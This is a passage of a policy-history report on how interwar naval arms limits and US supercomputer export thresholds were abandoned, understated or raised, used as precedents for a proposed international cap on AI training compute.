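Japan's demands grew as the treaty's supporters lost influence. In 1930 the navy's target was 70 per cent of American tonnage. In December 1932, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, Japan asked for 8 tons of battleship to every 11 American tons, 10 tons of heavy cruiser to every 12, and equality in everything else. About a year later, Admiral Kanji Kato wrote in the Japanese press that the country must insist on full equality. Another senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan's delegates would ask for parity at the 1935 conference and return home if they did not get it.

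*The Preliminary Negotiations of the Second London Naval Conference* (Kotani, 2017) dates the plan to leave to October 1933, when a naval officer, Shingo Ishikawa, secretly proposed that Japan denounce the Washington Treaty if Britain and the United States rejected its demands. The navy's hawks later adopted his plan. In June 1934, officers of the rank of captain and above petitioned the navy's leaders to end the treaty, warning that younger officers might otherwise act more hastily. The Supreme War Council settled the policy in August and early September. On 7 September, the American attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan had decided to end the treaty before the new year.

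Japanese diplomats were less frank. In October, Ambassador Matsudaira assured the British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, that the question of denunciation would arise only if the powers failed to agree. Davis, the American delegate, reported this to Washington in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations (Davis)*. Matsudaira may have hoped his assurance was true, but a month later Hirosi Saito, Japan's ambassador to the United States, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan would give notice whatever happened in London.

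Saito also said that Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit" for all navies, as the Taranaki Daily News's *No Ratios* (1934) reported. Under the version that Japan put to the British in October, Britain and the United States would choose the limit, and every other country could build up to it or stay below it. Japan also wanted to scrap all battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it classed as offensive. That would have left the Americans with few ships that could cross the Pacific and fight a major battle on the other side.

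Saito said prestige was part of the issue, and other Japanese representatives suggested it might be most of it. According to a diplomatic record published by the U.S. State Department, Matsudaira was sure Japan would never build up to a common limit once the other powers had conceded the principle of one. In July, an officer the navy had sent to sound out the Western powers had hinted that Japan might be content with its existing total tonnage, with some adjustments, if it had the right to build what it needed.

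On 7 November Britain offered Japan the equal status it said it wanted, in the text of a new agreement. Each country would declare its own building programme, provided that the programmes kept roughly to the old proportions. Matsudaira answered that Japan could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". Britain then offered to let Japan approach parity slowly, with little change before 1942 and faster growth after that. Japanese delegates discussed the details without instructions from Tokyo, but no agreement followed. The Americans had proposed cutting every fleet by a fifth and keeping the ratios unchanged, and would not have accepted a higher Japanese share even after 1942.

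### Two years' notice

Ambassador Saito delivered the notice on 29 December 1934. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he explained on behalf of Foreign Minister Hirota that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and therefore considered it "inadmissible to have the Treaty continue in force". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused. Saito also promised that Japan had no intention of pursuing "naval aggrandisement" and would work for a fairer agreement.

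Under the treaty's last articles, one country's notice ended the agreement for every country after two years. The limits therefore stayed in force until 31 December 1936, when the London Treaty was also due to expire. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), Secretary of State Cordell Hull accepted that Japan had a right to leave but rejected the argument for leaving. He held that every nation deserved equal security, but that countries with different defensive needs would not get it from equal armaments.

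The promised conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan's delegates had orders to sign nothing without parity with the United States. They were willing to let Britain exceed the common limit because of its wider responsibilities, which the British and Americans took as an attempt to divide them. No other delegation would accept a common limit even as a basis for talks, and the Japanese left on 15 January 1936. The Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936) quoted a Japanese spokesman as saying that his country did not mean to build up to the British and American level, and that American construction up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness in Japan.

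### The unused American allowance

He complained about American shipbuilding even though the Americans were building only what Japan had agreed they could have. For years they had built less than that, and Japan had grown used to a more favorable balance of naval strength than the one it had signed.

The gap between permitted and actual tonnage appeared in the smaller ships. There was none in capital ships in 1922, because the Washington Treaty cut fleets down to its limits at once. Andrade's 1966 thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes how the American navy tried and failed to get the tonnage that the London Treaty permitted. The Senate voted by a wide margin against a senator's proposal to state formally that the United States intended to build its full allowance. In May 1930, Congressman Fred Britten proposed 240,100 tons of new ships, at a cost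 of more than $500 million, to reach treaty strength by 1936, but Congress took no action on his bill. President Hoover regarded the treaty as a step towards disarmament and did not support expansion. In September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee talked with Hoover and afterwards told reporters that no wars were in sight.

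Hall also gives less idealistic reasons for the delay. New ships would be more useful in a future war than ships worn out by years of peacetime service, and finance ministries did not want to pay for tonnage that the next conference might abolish.

Japan built nearly all the tonnage it was allowed, because it had fewer shipyards than the United States and could not expand quickly in an emergency. Its leaders also worried about China and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. At the end of 1933, Japan was 600 tons below its limit under the London Treaty, not enough for one ordinary destroyer, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own limit.

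| Date | Ships counted | Limits in tons, US and Japan | Japan's share on paper | Actual tons, US and Japan | Japan's real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships | 525,000 and 315,000 | 60% | 500,650 and 301,320 | 60% |
| 1930, looking ahead to 1936 | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | 526,200 and 367,050 | 70% | about 355,000 and 367,000 | about 103% |
| End of 1933 | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | 526,200 and 367,050 | 70% | about 369,000 and 366,000 | about 99% |

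The middle row is a projection for 1936. It assumes that Congress would authorise nothing, leaving the United States short of the 171,100 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in Britten's bill, and that Japan would use its whole allowance. The last row assumes that the entire American shortfall was in those three classes. If it also included aircraft carriers, Japan's share across all four classes would be about 89%. Japan still had nine battleships to America's fifteen, so its fleet as a whole was well short of equality. Old American destroyers left over from the war make the totals rougher still. But the figures broadly agree with Hall's judgement that by 1934 Japan had "effective parity" simply because it had built up to its limits.

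President Roosevelt began building the American navy up to its treaty limits soon after he took office. In mid-1933 he put money from a job-creation programme into 32 warships. In March 1934 he signed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised 102 more ships and 1,184 naval aircraft by 1942, enough to reach those limits. Once both navies were at their limits, the American lead in cruisers, destroyers and submarines would grow from around 2,500 tons to 159,000. Japan had ordered ships in 1933 to offset the first American programme, but it had now used up its allowance and could not lawfully build more to offset the second.

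The Act therefore did put the fleets on course to match the treaty ratio in practice. It authorised ships without paying for them, and most of them did not exist when Japan gave notice nine months later, but it had changed the balance that Japanese officers could expect in 1940. Roosevelt presented the construction to Americans as a way to create jobs. His navy secretary, Claude Swanson, said the fleet should be second to none and able to protect all American possessions overseas. Japanese newspapers and politicians noticed that a fleet strong enough to defend the Philippines would also be strong enough to attack Japan.

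### Why a race looked better than 70%

American construction explains why Japan came to dislike the treaty more, but not by itself why Japan left. A weaker country might be expected to value a limit on its rival's fleet more once that rival starts to build, which had been Hamaguchi's argument in 1930.

The repeated game set out earlier makes Japan's decision harder to explain, because a state that gives two years' notice forgoes the one-time gain from a surprise breakout. It gets c (the payoff from compliance) until the treaty ends and p (the payoff from a race) afterwards, whereas staying would bring c throughout. So leaving is better only if p is larger than c, however much weight the state puts on the future. American building had reduced c, but somebody in Tokyo must still have thought that a race would be better, or have had other reasons to leave.

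Japan was in a poor financial position for a naval race. Two days before it gave notice, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the army and navy were taking about 47% of its budget, and that the national debt expected for 1936 was nearly equal to the national income of 1930 (Grew, 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). He could not see how Japan would pay for naval parity. The United States had idle shipyards and unemployed workers, and its officials were so confident of winning a race that they preferred no treaty to a ratio less favorable to them. When the talks collapsed, the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that a naval race would follow.

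According to Grew, the Japanese navy had planned on the assumption that the Americans would never build even to treaty strength. Two presidents had declined to do so, and the Depression and the American peace movement seemed to make it even less likely. On that assumption, leaving carried little risk, because a country that would not build the ships it was allowed was unlikely to build more once the limit was gone. If Grew was right, American restraint contributed to Japan's departure in two ways, first by making the eventual American build-up look like a loss to Japan and then by making a race look winnable.

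This is plausible, but Grew called his forecast guesswork, and part of it failed. He expected Japan to look for a compromise once it saw that the Americans were serious, but it had made none by January 1936, although the American programme was well under way. The dates also make it hard to explain Japan's decision mainly by American shipbuilding. Japan asked for much better ratios at Geneva in December 1932, when Hoover was still president and Congress was refusing to pay for ships, and Kanji Kato had been campaigning against the limits for ten years. But Japan's demand hardened from better ratios to full parity between then and the end of 1933, and Roosevelt's first programme came in those same months. Kotani describes the American build-up as an excuse for the Japanese navy to expand. It seems to have been more than an excuse, since it gave the treaty's opponents a true complaint to put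 before the public, but they would probably have pressed for a new agreement without it.

Naval doctrine helps explain why the opponents cared so much. *Kaigun* (Evans and Peattie, 1997), a history of the Imperial Japanese Navy, connects the navy's fixation on ratios to its plans for a single decisive battle, and describes its hope that a few enormous battleships could make up for American numbers. The 35,000-ton limit prohibited such ships, and American ships of the same size would have been too wide for the Panama Canal. An officer who believed in this plan therefore had a technical reason to think that p was higher than the budget figures implied. Doctrine explains the demand for parity less well, because the planners had calculated that they needed a ratio of 70%, which the London Treaty had very nearly given them outside battleships and heavy cruisers.

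Resentment of its inferior rank also helps explain Japan's decision. Japan was the only signatory in which the treaties themselves became a major political issue, and Hall traces this to the bitterness that the 1922 ratio left in naval and nationalist circles. Saito complained in Philadelphia that people looked down on his country as "a spoiled child who may run amok". In November 1934 Britain offered Japan equal status, but on terms that would still have bound it to a smaller fleet. Japan's refusal may suggest that it wanted more than rank, but a proud government could reasonably see the offer as the old ratio in politer words, so the refusal doesn't show how much Japan wanted status and how much it wanted ships.

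Japan had given the other powers good reason to fear what it would do with naval equality. By 1934 it had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations over the criticism that followed. The Spectator's *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) argued that a country with a different record might have had a fair claim to supremacy in its own waters, but that Japan's conduct in China made the claim untenable. Conquest had also made the army popular at home, and tension with the Soviet Union strengthened its claim on the budget. Grew reported that diplomats in Tokyo feared the navy wanted to match the army's deeds to keep its public standing. A naval threat from the United States helped the admirals compete with the generals for money.

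This would have mattered less if civilians had still been in charge. By 1934, anyone in Tokyo who wanted to keep the ratio was taking a personal risk. The naval envoy who toured the Western capitals that summer told the American attaché that no delegate who signed the existing ratio again could go home and live. The claim helped his negotiating position, but the shooting of Hamaguchi made it credible, and Grew wrote in December of a new plot by young officers to kill members of the government. This makes c and p for Japan as a whole less informative than they look, because the people making the decision were weighing the risk that a naval race would ruin the country in ten years against the risk that they would be shot for signing.

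Historians have generally focused on the navy's role. Asada attributes the decision largely to factions and poor leadership. According to the Japan Society's review of his later book on the Japanese navy, he considers Tomosaburo Kato its last effective leader, and the General Staff gained influence over the Ministry in the 1930s. Dingman, who draws on Asada, finds that Kanji Kato's followers ignored warnings from diplomats and generals that they were inviting an arms race. He also faults the British and Americans for sending less senior delegates than in 1930 and for having other strategies ready in case the talks failed. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) is more about the consequences, and treats the failure of the London conference as the start of the naval race that led to war in 1941.

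Dingman also points to a change in economic thinking in all three governments. In the 1920s they believed that cutting spending on weapons would bring prosperity, so finance ministers as well as diplomats had reason to support naval limits. By the mid-1930s, deficit spending seemed to revive economies, even when the money went to warships. The treaties therefore lost one of their strongest groups of supporters, for reasons that had little to do with whether the tonnage limits were fair.

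On this evidence, the American build-up explains when Japan left better than it explains why. The build-up removed an advantage that had made an unpopular treaty easier to accept. By then, the treaty's opponents controlled the institution that would decide, and they had wanted better terms since long before the advantage disappeared.

### How far the comparison with a compute cap goes

The common upper limit that Japan proposed had the same form as a compute cap, since every country would have been under one number and those below it could have decided whether to approach it. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore not give any party Japan's particular grievance, because it would assign nobody a lower rank. But Britain and the United States rejected the common limit because they were ahead and it would have let Japan draw level. Under a single compute cap, the leading country would likewise have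 to let its rivals draw level. Any government that thought its responsibilities entitled it to larger models than its rivals could use Hull's distinction between equal arms and equal security to object.

A compute cap would also bind countries in the opposite order. Japan, the weakest of the three main naval powers, was at its ceiling in smaller ships from 1930, while the strongest had tonnage to spare. Under a compute cap, the leader would reach the limit first, while its rivals still had headroom. The naval precedent is therefore too reassuring in one respect. Japan had to persuade itself that it could survive a race against a much larger economy, and it did so only after a decade of factional struggle, several bad assumptions and some political murders. A country that reached a compute cap first might have much better reason to believe that p was larger than c.

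The effect of a rival's unused allowance carries over more directly to AI. A leader held at 10^27 would watch the others catch up within the rules, much as Japanese officers watched American shipyards after 1933. If it had signed expecting them never to reach the cap, the agreement would seem worse to it every year. The naval case suggests that governments judge a limit partly by the balance they are used to, so if one side leaves its allowance unused for a long time, the agreement could be harder to keep once that side starts using it.

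A battleship took years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies a fair chance to respond before Japan had anything new at sea. But under a compute cap, a developer with the chips already in place could prepare throughout the notice period without breaking the agreement, then finish a run above the cap in weeks.

The ratios also limited whole fleets, whereas a compute cap limits each training run and lets a country do as many as it can afford. The nearest naval equivalent is the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship, which was the same for every signatory. Japan's notice ended both that limit and the ratios, although the ratios had caused most of the anger. The countries that remained at the London conference in January 1936 immediately tried to save some version of the battleship limit.

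## What did the countries that stayed do with the naval limits?

Governments exceeded the remaining naval limits in two ways. Some openly raised a limit under a clause that allowed this, so the other parties knew and could do the same. Others built ships well over a limit and understated their size, so the honest parties stayed at the old limit.

### Extra tonnage under the 1930 treaty

The tonnage limits of the 1930 London Treaty applied only to Britain, the United States and Japan, leaving out France and Italy, Britain's nearest naval rivals. Article 21, the escalator clause, addressed this gap. Under the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, any of the three could raise its own tonnage if it judged that new construction by a country outside the limits materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would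 add, in which categories of ship, and why, but it did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories.

On 15 July 1936 Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to dispose of by the end of the year, an increase of about 27% over its 150,000-ton destroyer limit. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that the United States announced it would do the same, "very reluctantly". Japan had a smaller limit, so the same percentage came to about 28,000 tons. It replied that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of submarines, according to *Old Naval Vessels*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

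Article 21 let the other countries respond only in the category that the first country had named, and Britain had named destroyers. Britain could not match Japan's submarines either, since its 36 modern submarines came to 44,769 tons, already below its limit of 52,700 (Papers Past, *Japanese Navy*). The American ambassador reported that British officials privately said they did not find the old Japanese submarines very alarming (Bingham, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The State Department still objected that Japan had no legal right to swap one category for another, and told Japan to invoke Article 21 itself.

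Japan agreed in December. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the American reply accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines, as long as it used Article 21. The Japanese embassy had cited only "the present international situation" and named no foreign shipbuilding, although the clause required some, and the Americans did not ask it to name any. Britain then used the clause again to keep five old cruisers, and Saito informed Washington that Japan was keeping one in response, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*.

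The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, a catalog of American diplomatic correspondence, dates Japan's formal notice on the submarines to 28 December 1936. The treaty expired three days later. Three governments, one of which was already leaving the treaty, had spent months following the correct procedure for raising a limit that was about to expire. This is weak evidence that officials follow treaty rules out of habit, because following the procedure required them to give up almost nothing. Every request was for ships that already existed, and nobody could refuse it.

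### The treaty of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936, to run until the end of 1942. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, battleships were limited to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000 tons. The parties also agreed to build no cruisers above 8,000 tons and no battleships below 17,500 tons until 1943, so that cruiser designs could not gradually grow into battleships. Each party had to send the others a new ship's dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before starting to build it.

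Neither Japan nor Italy had signed. President Roosevelt had asked in January for an escape clause in case Japan exceeded the limits, and the final text gave signatories several ways to be released from them.

The 14-inch limit on guns would automatically return to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington Treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Before the deadline, Britain planned to warn Japan against forcing other powers to use the escalator clause as well, which would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit, and it rose to 16 inches. Later in 1937 the United States, which had to choose guns for two battleships already under construction, asked the other powers to keep to 14 inches anyway, but they did not all agree.

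The tonnage limit did not change automatically in the same way, although the naval history site Navy General Board notes that people often assume it did. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, any party could notify the others that it needed to depart from the limits, stating exactly how far and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise.

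Article 26 covered other changes of circumstance, but it released a party only from the building programme it had declared for that year. A party could not cite another's construction within the treaty limits as a reason for invoking the article, so Japan's complaint about American construction up to those limits would not have counted.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

By early 1938 the three governments had heard repeated reports that Japan was building, or intended to build, battleships over the limit. One member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time magazine put the figure at 46,000. The Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that on 5 February the three had asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and had said that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action (Hansard (1938)). They wanted an answer by 20 February.

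Japan answered about a week early and gave no assurances. A Japanese Admiralty official said that giving them would be a step back "toward the yoke of the ratio system", according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Naval circles in Tokyo also argued that a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret. Japan's ambassador in London privately asked the British which assurances would be enough. The British wanted Japan to state that it had no ships outside the treaty limits built, under construction or planned, to give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and to warn them of any change. They expected little from the inquiry, and it led to nothing.

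Article 25 required an actual ship over the limit, and the three could not prove that one existed. Hull (1938) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram that Roosevelt approved, that "there is no completely convincing evidence." France had also been unable to establish with certainty that there was such a ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, therefore preferred to use Article 26, but that article would not have permitted larger ships.

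The governments agreed to say, in notes published on 1 April, that they had no alternative but to treat the reports as substantially correct, since Japan would not deny them (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*). They relied on Japan's silence in place of evidence. This was a reasonable guess, because Japan could easily have ended the matter if the reports were false. But it meant that a country outside the treaty could release all its members from the limits by refusing to answer a question.

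The three months of consultation were mostly an argument between Britain and the United States. The American navy wanted to act alone and depart from the limits for every type of ship, while Davis wanted to act jointly and only for the types the country would really build (Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*). The American government at first refused any new upper limit, but Britain wanted one of about 42,000 tons. At a meeting on 12 April, British representatives insisted that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that having no limit would start a building race in Europe (Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*).

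On 3 May the United States offered a limit of 45,000 tons, with guns still at 16 inches. When Britain pressed for less, Hull replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that the parties could have that figure or "complete freedom". He added that American planners had reached the figure after studying their own needs, and that there would be a limit at all largely because of British arguments.

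The three signed on 30 June 1938, and the new limit took effect the same day. According to Hansard, Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the Commons that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the three could agree on. He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would too. Germany, which had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a separate agreement with Britain in 1937, signed a matching increase, also on 30 June. The Soviet Union followed in July, and Italy joined in December.

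The suspicion about Japan was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. This broke no treaty, because Japan had been free of the limits since the end of 1936. The reports had understated the ship's size by a third or more, so no country could have matched it even under the higher limit. American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the size of *Yamato* and its sister ship until early 1944, according to a passage quoted by NavWeaps.

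### Ships heavier than their governments admitted

Japan had broken the limits earlier, while they still bound it. The 1922 treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and Japan's *Nachi* class exceeded that by at least 1,000 tons and more probably by 3,000. Because the ratios prevented Japan from having as many ships, its designers wanted each one to be better than its foreign equivalent, and the designs came out seriously overweight. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were also too heavy, and Germany's *Bismarck* was 7,600 tons over the battleship limit, according to NavWeaps.

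| Ships | Limit in tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nachi* class, Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 to 13,000 | 10 to 30% |
| *Zara* class, Italy | 10,000 | more than 11,000 | more than 10% |
| *Bismarck*, Germany | 35,000 | 42,600 | 22% |

The treaties of 1930 and 1936 provided for no inspectors, and navies learned the tonnage of foreign ships from the governments that owned them. The Italian secret came out by accident in August 1936, when the *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar after an explosion on board and the British there could see that it was overweight. Britain still kept trying that autumn to bring Italy into the 1936 treaty.

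Some officers in British naval intelligence concluded by early 1937 that Germany was probably lying about *Bismarck*, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The blog suggests that their superiors had reasons not to look closely, because the government was trying to appease Hitler and proof of cheating would have put pressure on Britain to build larger and more expensive ships. This is one writer's reading of British motives, but it fits the government's different treatment of Japan in 1938. Britain acted then on unproved reports about Japan, which had refused to sign anything, whereas Germany was a treaty partner whose signature Britain valued.

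*Bismarck* was far over Germany's limit until 1938, when the limit rose to 45,000 tons while the ship was still on the building slip. That put it about 2,400 tons under the maximum. Germany had neither asked for the increase nor admitted needing it. Britain was meanwhile asking European navies to stay below 40,000 tons, which *Bismarck* already exceeded.

### Why the maximum became the standard size

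The 1930 treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each, the most the 1922 treaty allowed. Britain's allowance averaged about 9,800 tons per ship and Japan's about 9,000, because Japan had some smaller, older ships. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the American navy's chief had asked for 10,000-ton cruisers as early as 1925. Because the 1930 treaty limited both the number of heavy cruisers and their total tonnage, a navy that built smaller ones could not use the tonnage it saved to build more of them.

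Britain tried for years to lower the maximum size of a battleship to 25,000 tons. It gave up in the mid-1930s, when Italy was building two ships of 35,000 tons, France was planning two and Germany was about to follow, according to Time. The treaty defined a battleship's working life as 26 years, so a government that chose a smaller one would save money once but have an inferior ship for all that time.

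The same thing happened after 1938. The next American battleships, the *Iowa* class, were designed to displace 45,000 tons. Navies could choose less, as Britain did by staying at 40,000, and France said it would stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher. But both countries had strong reasons to save money, and neither expected to fight Japan's largest ships alone.

Because navies designed every ship to the limit, any weight added during construction put the ship over it, and a foreign observer could not easily tell bad engineering from fraud. A compute cap could create the same problem if developers planned their largest runs to end just below 10^27 FLOP. Developers should feel less pressure to use the whole allowance than navies did with battleships, since a developer can replace a model within months and is allowed to train as many as it can afford.

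### Was the escalator clause worth having?

The best argument for the clause, Article 25, is that without it there would probably have been no limit on ship size in 1938. The United States was unwilling to stay at 35,000 tons while Japan built larger ships, and its navy wanted no agreement on size with anyone. Because the clause required consultation, Britain and France had three months to argue for a new limit, and the United States agreed to one. The parties also kept the limits on carriers and submarines and went on exchanging their building plans. Britain had warned that using the clause would bring down the whole system, but this did not happen before war began in September 1939.

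Papers Past's *Naval Expansion* also reported an argument from *The Times* of London that other countries would gain the right to build larger ships but need not use it. American battleships of 45,000 tons would give Britain no reason to build ships that large, because Britain did not expect to fight the United States.

The drawback was that unconfirmed reports about one country, Japan, raised the limit by 29% for all the others, including Germany, which was already cheating. The new limit came from the party that wanted the largest ships, so it required no restraint from that party. Article 25 let countries raise the limit, but nothing in the treaty would have brought it back to 35,000 tons, even if Japan had opened its shipyards in July 1938 and proved every report false.

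The clause seems to have done more good than harm in 1938, since the Americans would almost certainly have built the larger ships even without it. It did more to keep governments talking and exchanging plans than to limit battleships.

An escalator clause in a compute agreement would have to work much faster. If a run of 10^27 FLOP takes six weeks, a rival suspected of a hidden run could finish it and a second one before three months of consultation ended.

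## What happened to earlier limits on computing and AI when technology reached them?

Limits on computing come under pressure every year because chips improve even if no one sets out to test a rule, whereas the naval limits came under pressure when a government decided to build bigger ships. The United States has limited exports of fast computers for decades and exports of AI chips since 2022, and AI developers have set themselves conditions for training and releasing models. Most of these limits rose or loosened as the technology reached them. The 10^26 FLOP thresholds in American law don't show whether a cap would hold, because they require disclosure and don't prohibit anything.

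Governments raised some limits because buyers could get equally good machines elsewhere, so the limits no longer stopped anyone. They raised others that still worked because complying with them had become too burdensome. The second group is better evidence about a binding compute cap, because such a cap would also still be stopping someone. The two groups can be hard to tell apart, since a government that wants to relax a burdensome limit has an incentive to call it ineffective.

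### Fast computers

Until 2006 the United States rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from the machine's design. A company needed a licence to export a computer rated above a set limit. Officials could grant the licence, and usually did, so the limit worked more like a licensing threshold than a cap. From 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer's country. The table covers Tier 3, the group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

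| Date announced or in force | Licence needed above | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | Spread of fast computers around the world |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Advances in computing, harm to US industry |
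| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Advances in computing |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Wide commercial availability |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could link smaller computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New servers expected on the market |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Chinese systems already that fast, new unit |
| September 2016 | 12.5, up from 8.0 | Agreement with other exporting countries |
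| March 2023 | 70, up from 29 | New servers would exceed the old limit |

Most of the earlier figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. According to *Export Controls* (2002), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised it nearly a thousandfold.

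The first increases replaced limits that were pointless. By 1997 many personal computers exceeded 195 MTOPS, and most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit for military buyers had still applied, exporters would have needed a licence to sell an ordinary office computer to the Chinese army.

That explanation fits the later increases less well. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. A chip that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become about three times faster in those two and a half years. Officials had begun to set the limit by the server they expected companies to sell next, and a server can hold many chips. One of Intel's new Itanium chips was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them came to about 190,000, the limit President George W. Bush chose.

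The president's decision followed an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the most important long-term market, and that foreign firms would capture it if the limit did not change. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's justification had named as makers of these servers and found that only one, Unisys, was producing them in May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to because they saw little demand for them. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

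The old limit of 85,000 MTOPS cost American companies little. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences to export computers at or above that level, and the Commerce Department approved 15. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

Faster computers still mattered to weapons designers. Machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. According to a 2001 Energy Department report, even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told the auditors that the limit was based on the market and the government's ability to control sales, not on military uses.

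The 2002 increase looks premature. The State Department's best defence of it was that buyers could get the same power without a licence by linking many small computers into a cluster, which would have made the limit pointless however useful the restricted machines were. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine, and GAO noted that countries of concern had struggled to run the clusters they built. The government raised the limit while it still had some effect and cost little, because companies had persuaded officials that it would soon be ineffective and costly.

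### A law that required good reasons

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, Congress reversed some of the Clinton administration's relaxations after reports that American supercomputers had reached Russian and Chinese military research sites. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a fast computer to a Tier 3 country, and four departments could object. Before raising the limit, the president had to send Congress a report on the foreign supply of such computers, every significant military use of the ones he wanted to release, and what those uses would mean for American security.

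The limit kept rising even though GAO's auditors found fault with one justification after another. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1996 increase for relying on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that nobody could control fast computers any longer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the administration had not assessed all the military uses of computers at the January 2001 level. The auditors made similar criticisms of the 2002 increase, and of the next one in GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

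Congress at first made the president wait six months before a higher notification level took effect, and later cut the wait to 60 days. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the remaining requirements. Two decades later the Commerce Secretary was still sending Congress a report before each increase. The procedure remained in place but did not prevent any of the levels from being raised, because the law required the president to give reasons without letting anyone reject them. A compute agreement that let a party raise the cap after filing a safety assessment would have the same weakness.

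The rules also became harder to enforce once the computers had left the country. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules and installed them at the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Moving them to a commercial computing centre in the same city took two years of negotiations. In January 2002, more than 700 checks on exported computers were outstanding, some of them on machines that were by then too slow to be worth controlling. In China, the government decided when American officials could visit.

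### Exporting countries follow the largest

Other exporting countries had agreed to control the same machines, which makes this the closest precedent on record for an international threshold on computing power. Their forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, changes its control lists by consensus, but each member decides for itself which exports to license.

The United States therefore did not need the other members' permission when it raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. Theirs stayed at 28,000, which gave American companies an advantage over foreign competitors. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. The other members adopted the American number that December. A year later, the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls,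 announced the matching change in US rules. Similarly, in 1993 the United States announced a limit of 2,000 MTOPS under a separate agreement with Japan. Japan protested but raised its own limit to 1,500.

Members needed consensus to change the common list, but any of them could ignore it. The largest producer could do so first, and the others then had no commercial reason to keep following it. A compute cap would be harder to undo this way if it were a binding limit on each country, but not much harder if each government could interpret and enforce the limit for itself.

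### A new unit

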